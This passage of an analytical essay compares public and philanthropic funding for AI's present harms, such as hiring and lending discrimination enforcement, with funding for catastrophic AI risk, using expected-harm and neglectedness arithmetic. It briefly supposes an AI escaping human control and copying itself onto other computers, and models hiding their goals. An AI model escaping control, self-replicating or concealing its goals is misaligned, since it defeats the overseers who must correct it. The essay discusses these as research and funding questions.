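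Deterrence is one reason to choose a higher percentage. An employer may test its hiring software because it has seen the EEOC sue other companies, even if none of those suits involved software. In that case, the agency's ordinary cases help prevent AI harms, and some of their cost belongs in the count. That could justify a few per cent, but 20% would be difficult to justify, because about $65 million of the budget goes to complaints by federal employees and much of the rest concerns people who already have jobs.

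The $87 million in the bottom row could still be a reasonable guess for the whole government. Taking 5% of the budgets of four agencies the size of the EEOC would give the same amount, and the FTC's budget is similar to the EEOC's. Police forces and banks also spend heavily on fighting fraud, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

### What people can't see, they can't report

Counting this money doesn't show that people get the protection it is meant to buy, because they often can't tell that an algorithm rejected them. According to K-12 Dive, an iTutorGroup applicant was rejected immediately, applied again about a day later with a more recent date of birth, and got an interview. Her test worked because the rule depended on one fact, but changing one detail may reveal nothing if a model weighs hundreds.

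Companies can make detection harder still. Rite Aid didn't tell customers that it was using face recognition and discouraged employees from revealing it. Federal law required Earnest to give rejected borrowers specific reasons, but the menu its staff chose from sometimes lacked the real reason, so they picked another, and the borrower wouldn't have known to complain about the real one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but the model sometimes failed to produce one. Employees then had to work out why the lending model had declined someone without being able to see how it had reached the decision.

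This makes a small caseload weaker evidence that the problem is small. If 10,000 people lose jobs to biased software and 100 of them find out, the EEOC can receive at most 100 charges from them. The maximum would be the same if only 100 people had been harmed and all of them knew. The caseload helps to estimate what the agency spends on AI, but is little help in estimating what it would need to spend.

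Court records have a similar gap. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, describe two recent decisions in which people alleged that AI contributed to their rejection. They note that an employer can defeat such a claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI. Even a careful search of judgments would therefore leave some cases unclassified.

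Enforcement can sometimes begin without a victim's complaint. An attorney general can demand a lender's records, and a researcher can send matched applications to an employer to see which ones succeed. A small dedicated grant for such research might make a large public budget more useful by giving an agency a reason to act.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Governments can also redirect an enforcement budget. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing hiring algorithms for unequal effects, which it had cited when supporting Mobley. In September 2025 it told staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact, leaving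 the workers who had filed them to sue on their own.

An executive order can't repeal the doctrine, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. But the order affects AI cases more than most. Modern screening models rarely contain an explicit rule about age or race, so a challenge usually has to start with the results, as Mobley's and Massachusetts's did. Some cases don't need the doctrine. iTutorGroup's alleged rule named an age, so the EEOC could still bring that case as intentional discrimination, and the FTC's case against Rite Aid rested on a failure to take precautions.

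According to the EEOC's budget justification, the agency is now concentrating on the administration's priorities, which include discrimination arising from diversity programmes, bias against American workers, and antisemitism and anti-Christian bias. These are also civil-rights cases, and people disagree about which deserve priority. For estimating AI funding, though, the change in priorities matters more than the 4% fall in the budget between fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Suppose, using invented shares, that 5% of the 2026 budget would have gone to AI harms under the old policy, and that four fifths of that would have depended on disparate impact. The policy change would then reduce the AI-related amount from $21.8 million to $4.4 million.

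Staffing has also fallen faster than funding. The budget justification shows a drop of 11% in a year, to the equivalent of 1,803 full-time employees. AFGE, a union of federal employees, quotes the agency's inspector general as warning that the agency probably can't maintain its previous output. The EEOC expects to resolve more charges in 2026 than in 2025, but resolving a charge can mean closing the file without a remedy. Its funding for fiscal year 2027 is also uncertain. In April 2026 House Republicans proposed $379.5 million, compared with the White House's request for $455 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026).

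Federal protection for borrowers has shrunk in the same way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau helps enforce the credit law that Massachusetts used against Earnest. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half, and that November the bureau proposed a rule under which the law would no longer cover disparate impact. A 2024 estimate of AI-related enforcement would therefore be a poor guide to enforcement in late 2026.

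### Who can make up the difference?

Private plaintiffs can still use the doctrine. Jerry Maatman, a partner at Duane Morris, a law firm that represents employers, says on the firm's podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* are pressing ahead with the theory that the order removed from EEOC actions. But Workday has argued that the age-discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits agree, according to HR Dive. An older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta may therefore have a weaker case than one in San Francisco.

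State agencies can replace more of the lost enforcement, at least where they want to. Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest less than three months after the executive order. Its attorney general had already issued an advisory in 2024 that the state's existing laws apply to AI. Some states are also adding new laws. Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. State law may also apply outside the state's borders. Lin let the claims under California law against Workday continue because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there.

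These replacements depend partly on the federal government. The EEOC pays state, local and tribal agencies about $30 million a year, mainly to investigate charges, so a deep cut to its budget could reduce theirs. The Massachusetts case also drew on federal credit law. If that law stops covering disparate impact, the state would have to rely more on its own statute, and companies would probably contest that.

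European regulators rely on privacy law. In December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision, which the General Data Protection Regulation restricts, if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million over its face-recognition database. Such decisions protect people in Europe, but they help a rejected applicant in Texas only if a company changes its product everywhere. European enforcement spending therefore can't simply replace US federal funding that has been withdrawn.

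### The same rule for catastrophic risk

If civil-rights enforcement counts as spending on AI's present harms, general security spending has to count as spending on its catastrophic risks. Vaccines and network defences, like the other resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour, help whether or not an attacker used AI.

These budgets are much larger than the EEOC's. In fiscal year 2024, the United States gave roughly $3 billion to the agency that defends civilian computer networks, $2.5 billion to nuclear non-proliferation programmes and $1 billion to the office that develops drugs and vaccines for biological attacks and pandemics, for a total of about $6.5 billion. The next table applies the same three percentages to these programmes and to the EEOC, then adds the results to the $608 million and $62 million in grants.

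| Share counted | Added to catastrophic risk | Added to present harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $65 million | $4.4 million | 10 to 1 |
| 5% | $325 million | $21.8 million | 11 to 1 |
| 20% | $1,300 million | $87.1 million | 13 to 1 |

Counting unlabelled money on both sides slightly increases the ratio, whereas counting it only for present harms reduces it to as little as 4 to 1. The two-sided comparison is unfair to present harms because it sets three programmes against one agency. Adding the FTC, state attorneys general and fraud investigators would lower the ratio.

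There is also no reason for the percentages to match. Most cyberattacks are far from catastrophic, and a network defence that stops an AI-assisted thief from emptying a pensioner's bank account prevents a present harm. In the 20% row, moving half of the cyber money to present harms would leave $1.6 billion for catastrophic risk and $450 million for present harms, a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

These programmes also cover only some of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and they do little about loss of control. Good network security could make it harder for an AI system that had escaped human control to copy itself onto other computers. But vaccines and guards at nuclear sites don't help researchers tell whether a model is hiding its goals, and research on that question depends mostly on dedicated grants and AI companies' own safety budgets.

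Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the $608 million goes to preventing people from misusing AI to cause a catastrophe and the rest goes to loss of control. General security spending would then add between $65 million and $1.3 billion to the $203 million for misuse, while almost no public programme would add to the $405 million for loss of control. A grant tally is therefore likely to leave out a lot of money relevant to AI-designed pathogens, whereas most of what it leaves out on loss of control is likely to be company spending.

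## Dividing the money by the size of the problem

Even a complete count of the money would leave the sizes of the two problems out of the comparison. Analysts can allow for them by dividing each budget by the harm it addresses. This adjustment is normalisation:

**spending per unit of expected harm = annual spending ÷ expected harm per year**

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, so a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100 expected deaths. Medical researchers have compared funding for diseases with the harm they do for decades, with much better data than anyone has for AI.

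### Research funding and the burden of disease

In the 1990s, members of Congress complained that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, favoured some diseases over others. *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting* (Johnson, 1998) reports that NIH said it followed scientific opportunity, while critics accused it of following politics.

Gross, Anderson and Powe tested the complaint in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999. They compared NIH's 1996 spending on 29 conditions with several measures of burden, including new cases, existing cases, deaths, years of life lost and disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Funding was unrelated to the number of new or existing cases and only weakly related to deaths and years of life lost. DALYs predicted funding best,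 but they explained only 39% of the variation.

Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the analysis with 2006 spending. DALYs explained 33% of the variation in funding, so funding matched burden no more closely than before, even though an expert panel had advised NIH in 1998 to give burden more weight. The ratios in this table are their funding figures divided by their figures for deaths and DALYs.

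| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 | Per death | Per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | $2,902 million | $207,000 | $4,980 |
| Breast cancer | $718 million | $13,500 | $1,050 |
| Peptic ulcer | $17 million | $4,300 | $425 |
| Lung cancer | $266 million | $1,500 | $190 |
| Depression | $335 million | $335,000 | $73 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | $67 million | $510 | $41 |

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Depression gets more than 200 times as much money per death as lung cancer but less than half as much per DALY, because it disables millions of people but appears as the cause of few deaths. But Gross and colleagues found that AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia were relatively well funded whether they used deaths, years of life lost or DALYs.

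Whether a disease counts as underfunded also depends on the standard for "enough". Across all 29 conditions, NIH spent about $430 per DALY, and peptic ulcer got roughly that much. Yet Gillum and colleagues list it as underfunded by $105 million, about six times what it received. They calculated expected funding from what NIH usually spends at a given burden, and NIH gives a disease with twice the burden only about 37% more money. Small diseases therefore tend to get much more per DALY than large ones, and peptic ulcer got far less than a disease of its size usually does. "Underfunded" in their main results means that a disease gets less than NIH usually gives at that burden, which is different from getting less than it deserves.

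A disease can also become better funded on this measure without receiving more money. Funding for research on perinatal conditions, which affect babies around birth, went from $124 million below the expected level in 1996 to $297 million above it in 2006, mainly because the burden of these conditions fell by 55%.

Later studies suggest that NIH mostly repeats its earlier decisions. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) found that, across 46 diseases, burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, whereas funding in 2008 explained 88%. Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found that burden explained less than 3% of the variation across 27 diseases. They think a recent surge in money for Alzheimer's research made the match between funding and burden worse.

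None of these studies shows that NIH should fund diseases in proportion to their burden, because diseases also differ in tractability. A proportional budget could spend heavily on a major disease for which scientists have no promising leads, and leave a vaccine for a smaller one untested. Gillum and colleagues add that a disease may need less new research if doctors already know how to prevent it, as with many illnesses caused by smoking. Other funders may also pay for some of the needed research. In 2006, drug and biotechnology companies spent 1.6 times as much on research as NIH did, but nobody publishes a full breakdown of their spending by disease.

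### The same calculation for AI

Suppose that funders spend $300 million a year on catastrophic risk, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today at some point in the next century. The budget is invented. If the probability is p, expected deaths per year are:

**p × 8 billion ÷ 100 = p × 80 million**

| Probability over the century | Expected deaths per year | Spending per expected death |
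|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4 million | $125 |
| 0.38% | 304,000 | $990 |
| 0.0375% | 30,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.001% | 800 | $375,000 |

Now suppose that funders spend $100 million a year on present harms, and that these harms reduce people's welfare by as much as 10,000 deaths a year would. That is $10,000 per equivalent death. We can find the probability at which both agendas get the same amount by setting the two ratios equal:

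**$300 million ÷ (p × 80 million) = $100 million ÷ 10,000**

The break-even probability is p = 0.0375%, or about 1 in 2,700. Someone who thinks the risk is higher should conclude that catastrophic risk gets less money for its size, despite having three times the budget, and someone who thinks it is lower should conclude that it gets more. Both conclusions concern average spending, and diminishing returns could still make the next dollar more useful in the area that already gets more for its size.

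The break-even probability rises with the gap between the budgets. It would be about 0.12% for the $608 million and $62 million in annual grants compared earlier.

### Who thinks the risk is that high?

The 3% and 0.38% in the table are the median AI expert's and median superforecaster's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

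The two groups were not random samples. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have been unusually receptive to arguments about extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

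Results since then haven't settled which group was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the first 38 questions with known answers and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it more, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four AI benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from the experts. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low risk estimates. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and forecasters with better short-term records did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

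The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 2% probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. If such a catastrophe killed 10% of people, spending per expected death in the example would be about $1,900 in the slow case and $375 in the rapid one. More deaths would lower both figures.

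A February 2026 survey produced a much higher number. Among 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on such risks, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. It would be a mistake to use 25% in the example, which would give $15 per expected death, because the question covered every cause, not only AI, and people can lose control of their future without dying. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. The organisers also invited people who already work on these risks, so the result is poor evidence of what experts in general believe.

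Even these respondents didn't think a high risk was enough reason to spend more. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their average answer on resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14. But 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

All of these group medians are above the break-even probabilities for their outcomes, which are 0.0375% for extinction and 0.375% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Individual forecasts vary far more. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that 7 of 163 participants in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. The middle 90% of the remaining forecasts ran from about 0.00009% to 37%, which corresponds to a range from $4 million down to $10 per expected death.

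People also find it hard to express very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. A change that large would move any of the medians for extinction well below the break-even probability. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be less influenced by the format of the question, but the organisers hadn't tested whether it changed their estimates.

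### How many lives does extinction cost?

The example counts only the 8 billion people alive today. Someone who also counts people who would otherwise be born gets a larger expected harm from the same probability, and so a lower break-even point. The more of these people they count, the lower the break-even point is.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that there will be 10 million billion future lives if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations like this one exaggerate the value of reducing the risk by many orders of magnitude.

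His first objection is that existential risk recurs. For all those lives to be lived, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Ord puts the risk for this century at about one in six. People today may be able to reduce the risk over the next few decades, but they probably can't control it for ten million centuries.

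Second, preventing one catastrophe doesn't protect people from the others. If the total risk is r in every century, humanity can expect to last about 1 ÷ r centuries. That is 5 centuries at 20% and 100 at 1%.

Thorstad applies this to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's well-known estimate of the value of biosecurity. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, each year of life saved cost between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad assumes a background risk of 20% per century and a programme that reduces only this century's risk, and gets $250 to $1,000 per year of life saved. He compares this with about $100 for the best global health charities.

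His third objection is that the population may shrink. Demographers expect it to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that only about 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.8 children per woman, and fewer if it settles lower.

The next table puts these assumptions into the AI example. The rows with a constant risk assume 8 billion lives per century.

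| Lives that extinction would cost | Number | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 0.0375% |
| People alive today and 30 billion future people | 38 billion | 0.008% |
| Constant risk of 20% per century | 40 billion | 0.0075% |
| Constant risk of 1% per century | 800 billion | 0.0004% |
| Bostrom's estimate | 10 million billion | 0.00000003% |

At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, catastrophic risk gets less money for its size than present harms in every row. The dispute about future people affects this ranking only if the estimate is much lower. At 0.001%, for example, catastrophic risk gets more money for its size than present harms in the first three rows and less in the last two.

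If AI's share of the total extinction risk stays the same, a higher total doesn't increase the expected number of lives lost to AI extinction this century, because it also shortens the expected future. Suppose AI accounts for half of the total risk in every century. If the total is 20%, the chance of AI extinction this century is 10% and 40 billion lives are at stake, so the expected loss is 4 billion lives. If the total is 1%, the chance is 0.5% and 800 billion lives are at stake, so the expected loss is again 4 billion.

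Defenders of the larger estimates reply that the danger may be temporary. Ord thinks humanity is in an unusually risky period, after which the risk could fall to a permanently low level. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), argues that we should give this possibility some weight, and that even a small weight keeps the expected value enormous. A 1% chance of reaching Bostrom's future is worth 100 trillion lives, or 12,500 times the number of people alive today.

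The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the value then comes from one scenario whose probability is a guess. Changing the guess from 1% to 0.0001% reduces the answer by a factor of 10,000, and it's hard to say what evidence would favour either figure. Some philosophers also reject the principle that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh a large and likely benefit. A donor who shares that doubt, or who gives no weight to people who may never exist, can still use the first row of the table.

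### Can we measure a rights violation in welfare?

The 10,000 deaths on the other side of the example stand for harms that mostly don't kill anyone, so somebody has to decide how many wrongful arrests or biased rejections are as bad as one death. Researchers who calculate DALYs have standard weights for disabilities, but they have no comparable weight for a night in a cell after a false face-recognition match.

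Suppose a wrongful arrest is as bad as losing two weeks of healthy life, and a death takes away 50 years. Then 1,300 wrongful arrests are as bad as one death. Many people would object that this misses what is wrong with the arrests. The police had a duty to each person not to arrest them without good reason, even if the arrest left that person unharmed. A company that illegally rejected borrowers likewise owes them compensation, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Thorstad mentions rights and duties of repair among the other possible objections to putting existential risk first, though his own argument doesn't depend on them.

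We can at least calculate how much extra weight the rights violations would need. For the two agendas to be equally funded in the example, present harms would have to count for about ten times their welfare loss at a probability of 0.38%, and 80 times at 3%. Someone who believes that no amount of welfare can outweigh a right will reject both numbers, and normalisation can't rank the two agendas for that person.

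However, rights may not favour present harms as clearly as this suggests. A company that builds a system with a 3% chance of killing everyone exposes billions of people to that risk without their consent, which arguably violates their rights too. Duties of repair also fall mainly on whoever did the damage, so they are a strong reason to make a lender compensate borrowers it harmed, but they give less guidance to a foundation that harmed nobody and is choosing between two grants.

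### How much present harm is there?

The figure of 10,000 deaths a year is invented because no one has a good estimate. Harm from AI is hard to measure even where losses are recorded. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But that total, like the EEOC's data on discrimination charges, doesn't show how many cases involved AI.

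If we value a death at $10 million, an invented but not unusual figure, the whole $21 billion is equivalent to 2,100 deaths. The part caused by AI must be smaller. But the $21 billion covers one kind of harm in one country, many victims never report their losses, and losing $10,000 hurts a poor pensioner much more than it hurts a bank.

A count also needs a baseline. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year, and the loan officers it replaced wrongly rejected 800. The harm is 1,000 rejections if we count all the model's mistakes and 200 if we count only the increase. The higher number is more useful for deciding whether the rejected applicants deserve a remedy, while the lower one better measures how much damage AI has done. If the model made fewer mistakes than the loan officers, the second method would count it as a benefit, even though the people it wrongly rejected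 would have just as much reason to complain.

The break-even probability is proportional to the estimate of present harms. If those harms are equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year, it falls to 0.00375%. At 1 million deaths a year, it rises to 3.75%, which is above the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament.

Small losses to a very large number of people could add up to as much harm as a million deaths a year. That figure sounds far too high, since it is more than twice the number of young people malaria killed in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019. But if each person who dies loses 50 years of life, a million deaths take away 50 million years, which is less than four days for each of 5 billion people. Constant surveillance at work or a stream of fraudulent messages might reduce some people's welfare by that much in a year, though probably not for 5 billion people.

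Some philosophers would reject this addition because they deny that small burdens can add up to something as bad as a death, however many people bear them. On their view, an estimate of present harms should mainly count people who are badly harmed, such as someone who loses a home to fraud or spends months in jail because of a false match. Researchers could estimate the number of such people from court files and victim surveys more easily than they could measure a few lost days for everybody.

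## What the next dollar does, as against the total

Even with better estimates of harm, donors would still have only an average, and the next dollar may do much more or much less good than earlier dollars. People who infer a high marginal return from low total funding usually rely on diminishing returns. The first donors pay for the best projects, so later donors choose among worse ones.

### How a low total becomes a high return

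A simple model of diminishing returns uses a logarithm:

**benefit = S × k × ln(R)**

S is scale, k is tractability and R is the field's resources. Each doubling of resources does the same amount of good, whether it takes a field from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The benefit of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

**benefit of the next dollar = S × k ÷ R**

This is the three-factor formula again, with 1 ÷ R as neglectedness.

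Suppose one field has $200 million and another has $500 million, and S × k is 1,000 units in both (all figures are invented). The next $1 million does 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5 units of good in the smaller field and 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 units in the larger one. It does 2.5 times as much good in the smaller field, which matches the ratio of funding. But if S × k is three times as high in the larger field, the next $1 million does 6 units of good there, or 1.2 times as much as in the smaller field. A donor could then give the larger field another $100 million before the two became equally good choices.

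Returns need not be logarithmic. Oesterheld argues that returns curves can differ in both scale and shape, so the same budget can imply different marginal returns in different fields. If returns diminish more slowly, the next dollar might yield S × k ÷ √R, and the smaller field's 2.5-fold advantage then shrinks to √2.5, or about 1.6. The table compares four shapes, assuming that S × k is equal in both fields. Its last column uses the illustrative annual totals from earlier, $62 million for present harms and $608 million for catastrophic risk.

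| Benefit of the next dollar | $200 million against $500 million | $62 million against $608 million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: S × k | No difference | No difference |
| Slowly diminishing: S × k ÷ √R | Smaller field wins by 1.6 times | Smaller field wins by 3.1 times |
| Logarithmic: S × k ÷ R | Smaller field wins by 2.5 times | Smaller field wins by 10 times |
| Increasing: S × k × √R | Larger field wins by 1.6 times | Larger field wins by 3.1 times |

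The shape of the curve also affects the break-even probability of extinction. In the earlier example, with $300 million for catastrophic risk and $100 million for present harms, spending per unit of harm was equal at a probability of 0.0375%. With equal tractability, the next dollar also does equal good at that probability on the logarithmic curve. On the square-root curve, the break-even probability falls to about 0.022%, because tripling the budget divides the value of the next dollar by about 1.7 instead of 3. We can't tell from funding totals which curve is right, because they don't measure results.

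### Start-up costs

The logarithmic model gives strange answers for very small budgets. If two fields have equal scale and tractability, the model implies that the next dollar is 200,000 times as valuable in a field with $1,000 as in one with $200 million. In practice, the field with $1,000 may have no staff, no data and nobody who knows how to spend the money.

In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes finding animal-welfare problems that apparently nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. At first he counted this neglect as an advantage, but he came to see it as a disadvantage too, because starting work on a new cause has set-up costs.

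Suppose, using invented figures, that a new legal clinic wants to help tenants whom screening software has wrongly rejected. It needs $300,000 to hire lawyers and get access to data before it can take a case, and each case then costs $2,000. A grant of $300,000 helps nobody. A grant of $500,000 helps 100 tenants at an average of $5,000 each, and $1.3 million helps 500 tenants at $2,600 each. An existing clinic could help one more tenant with its next $2,000. A small donor should therefore prefer the existing clinic, even though it has more money, unless other donors will pay the new clinic's start-up costs.

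### Thresholds and political reform

Campaigns to pass laws can have thresholds too, since one that almost passes a bill may achieve nothing. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, uses the term "systemic interventions" for projects that have increasing returns once spending on them is large enough. He gives an example with two donors who can each support a reform or an ordinary project. Together they do 2 units of good if both support the reform and 1 unit if both support the ordinary project. If they split, they do only 0.6, because the reform needs both donors.

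A donor who expects the other donor to choose the ordinary project gets 0.6 by backing the reform and 1 by joining in, so the ordinary project looks better. If both reason this way, together they do half as much good as they could have. Broi blames the assumption of diminishing returns, which encourages donors to fund the easiest gains first and gives them little reason to pool or save their money. He claims only that this method could miss an excellent systemic intervention, not that one exists.

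He also suggests that easy gains can make reform harder later. If a charity provides a service that the state should provide, the people best able to lobby the state may turn to the charity and stop lobbying. A clinic for rejected tenants might similarly reduce pressure for a law on screening software, although it might also uncover cases that persuade legislators to pass one.

Broi concedes that uncertainty about the threshold can restore diminishing returns. If a campaign is equally likely to need any amount up to $20 million, each $1 million raises its chance of success by five percentage points. If it is more likely to need a small amount than a large one, returns diminish. But if donors are almost sure that the campaign needs between $9 million and $11 million, the first $9 million does almost nothing, and each of the next two million adds about 50 points.

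Freiman (2025) raises a stronger objection in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*. He imagines a lake in which hundreds of children are drowning while volunteers build a fence around it. The next volunteer should be a lifeguard, because one more lifeguard will save several children, while one more fence-builder won't decide whether the fence gets built. He thinks most individual contributions to political change are like extra work on the fence.

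This seems right for someone with an afternoon to spare, but less convincing for foundations, which can be large enough to pay for the whole fence. A small chance of making a difference can also be worth paying for. Suppose $1 million raises the chance of passing a law by one percentage point, and the law would prevent 20,000 wrongful rejections. On average, the money would prevent 200 rejections at $5,000 each, the same cost per tenant as the clinic with the $500,000 grant. Freiman accepts that institutional change is sometimes the best use of an individual's resources, and in those cases effective altruism already recommends it.

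Thresholds don't consistently favour either agenda. Gebru and her co-authors mainly want regulation, and many people who worry about catastrophe want it too. A small field far below its threshold may be a worse choice than a large one close to its own.

### What other funders know, and what they will do later

A low budget can also mean that well-informed donors assessed a project and decided against it. Suppose two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous behaviour seem equally good to an outside donor, and one has $4 million while the other has $1 million. Under the logarithmic model, the next dollar does four times as much good at the second. But an expert funder may have given the first more because it is four times as effective at any given budget, in which case the next dollar would do equal good at both. An outsider who considered these two explanations equally likely should expect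 the next dollar to do, on average, 2.5 times as much good at the second nonprofit, rather than four.

If every funder had the same values and knew all the facts, they would move money until the last dollar to each project they funded did the same amount of good. Projects with no funding would be the ones that weren't worth starting, so neglect would be a sign of low value.

The funders of the two AI agendas disagree about what matters, and few of them compare an audit of lending software with a test for models that hide their goals. A funding gap between the agendas is therefore weak evidence of which has better projects, so neglectedness may be a more useful clue when comparing the agendas than within catastrophic-risk work, where one expert funder has already considered many of the options.

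Neglectedness is most useful to donors when they can identify a reason for it unrelated to how well a project would work. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gives an example in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion with the political theorist Rob Reich. People who would benefit from a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections and have too little money to attract drug companies, so others might underfund even an excellent vaccine. Future generations are in a similar position, and so, to some extent, are borrowers who don't know that a model rejected them.

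Donors also need to consider future funding, one of the complications in Oesterheld's discussion of neglectedness. In the earlier example, two fields have the same S × k and budgets of $200 million and $500 million. If other donors will certainly give the smaller field another $800 million, and it makes no difference when the money arrives, a donor should treat the smaller field's budget as $1 billion. If the larger field expects no new money, the next dollar then does twice as much good there as in the smaller field, instead of 40% as much.

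Timing often matters, though. Money that arrives in 2030 can't prevent a catastrophe in 2028 or compensate someone who lost a home in 2026, and some work, such as training researchers, has to come first. Expected funding lowers the value of projects that later donors would have paid for anyway, but it can raise the value of projects that help those donors spend well.

### Neglectedness as a first filter

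Because of these problems, comparing budgets is a poor way to choose between two grants. But someone with a hundred possible causes can't study them all, and adding up budgets is much quicker than reading proposals. A very large gap is also informative even if the model is wrong in many ways. If one field has a thousand times as much money as another, the smaller field has a 1,000-fold advantage on the logarithmic curve and still a 32-fold advantage on the square-root curve. A 2.5-fold gap is much weaker evidence.

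A first grant in a nearly empty field can also be worth making for what donors learn from it. If the tenants' clinic finds few wrongful rejections, later donors know to look elsewhere. They would probably learn less from one more grant to a field with fifty clinics.

Large funders use the filter. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because it is "not as neglected" as other problems. Using the filter to help decide what to investigate is sensible, but it could stop staff from noticing a reform that needs only a little more money to succeed.

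### The money expected after 2026

Catastrophic-risk funding in 2026 is a good test of these ideas because so much of it may still be on the way. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of over 50%. The BusinessDay column *The money is changing. Africa’s institutions should be ready for it* reports that Berger expected 50% growth in each of the next two years, which would mean at least $1.5 billion in 2026 and $2.25 billion in 2027. By September, Semafor reported that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, ahead of that schedule.

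Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that donors other than her and Dustin Moskovitz supplied more than $200 million of the 2025 total. The couple could also keep giving for years without those donors. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and their foundation's assets at about $10 billion, which together could fund $2 billion a year for ten years. They also moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, and plan to put any significant return into philanthropy.

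Much larger sums depend on Anthropic and OpenAI. Spread over ten years, the $37.8 billion in pledges from Anthropic's founders would provide $3.8 billion a year if the company kept its February valuation. That is almost three times the earlier illustration's $1.4 billion for all catastrophic-risk commitments in 2026. But the founders haven't said which causes will get the money, and Anthropic's stock-market listing makes it easier for them to sell shares but doesn't oblige them to give anything away.

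In the Asterisk discussion, Berger estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic might have about $400 billion for philanthropy of every kind. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to the often-quoted $40 billion. Reich pointed out that after earlier waves of new wealth, even rich donors gave away only 1% or 1.5% a year. He worries that many will use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax benefit but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, compared with the 5% that American law requires of private foundations. Reich answered that the average includes accounts that may sit untouched for a lifetime.

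The table shows how much this disagreement matters. It assumes logarithmic returns and uses an invented figure of 5% for the share of new spending that goes to catastrophic AI risk, on top of the $1.4 billion.

| Share of the $400 billion spent each year | New spending on all causes | Added to catastrophic AI risk | Value of the next dollar, compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $6 billion | $0.3 billion | 82% |
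| 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion | 58% |
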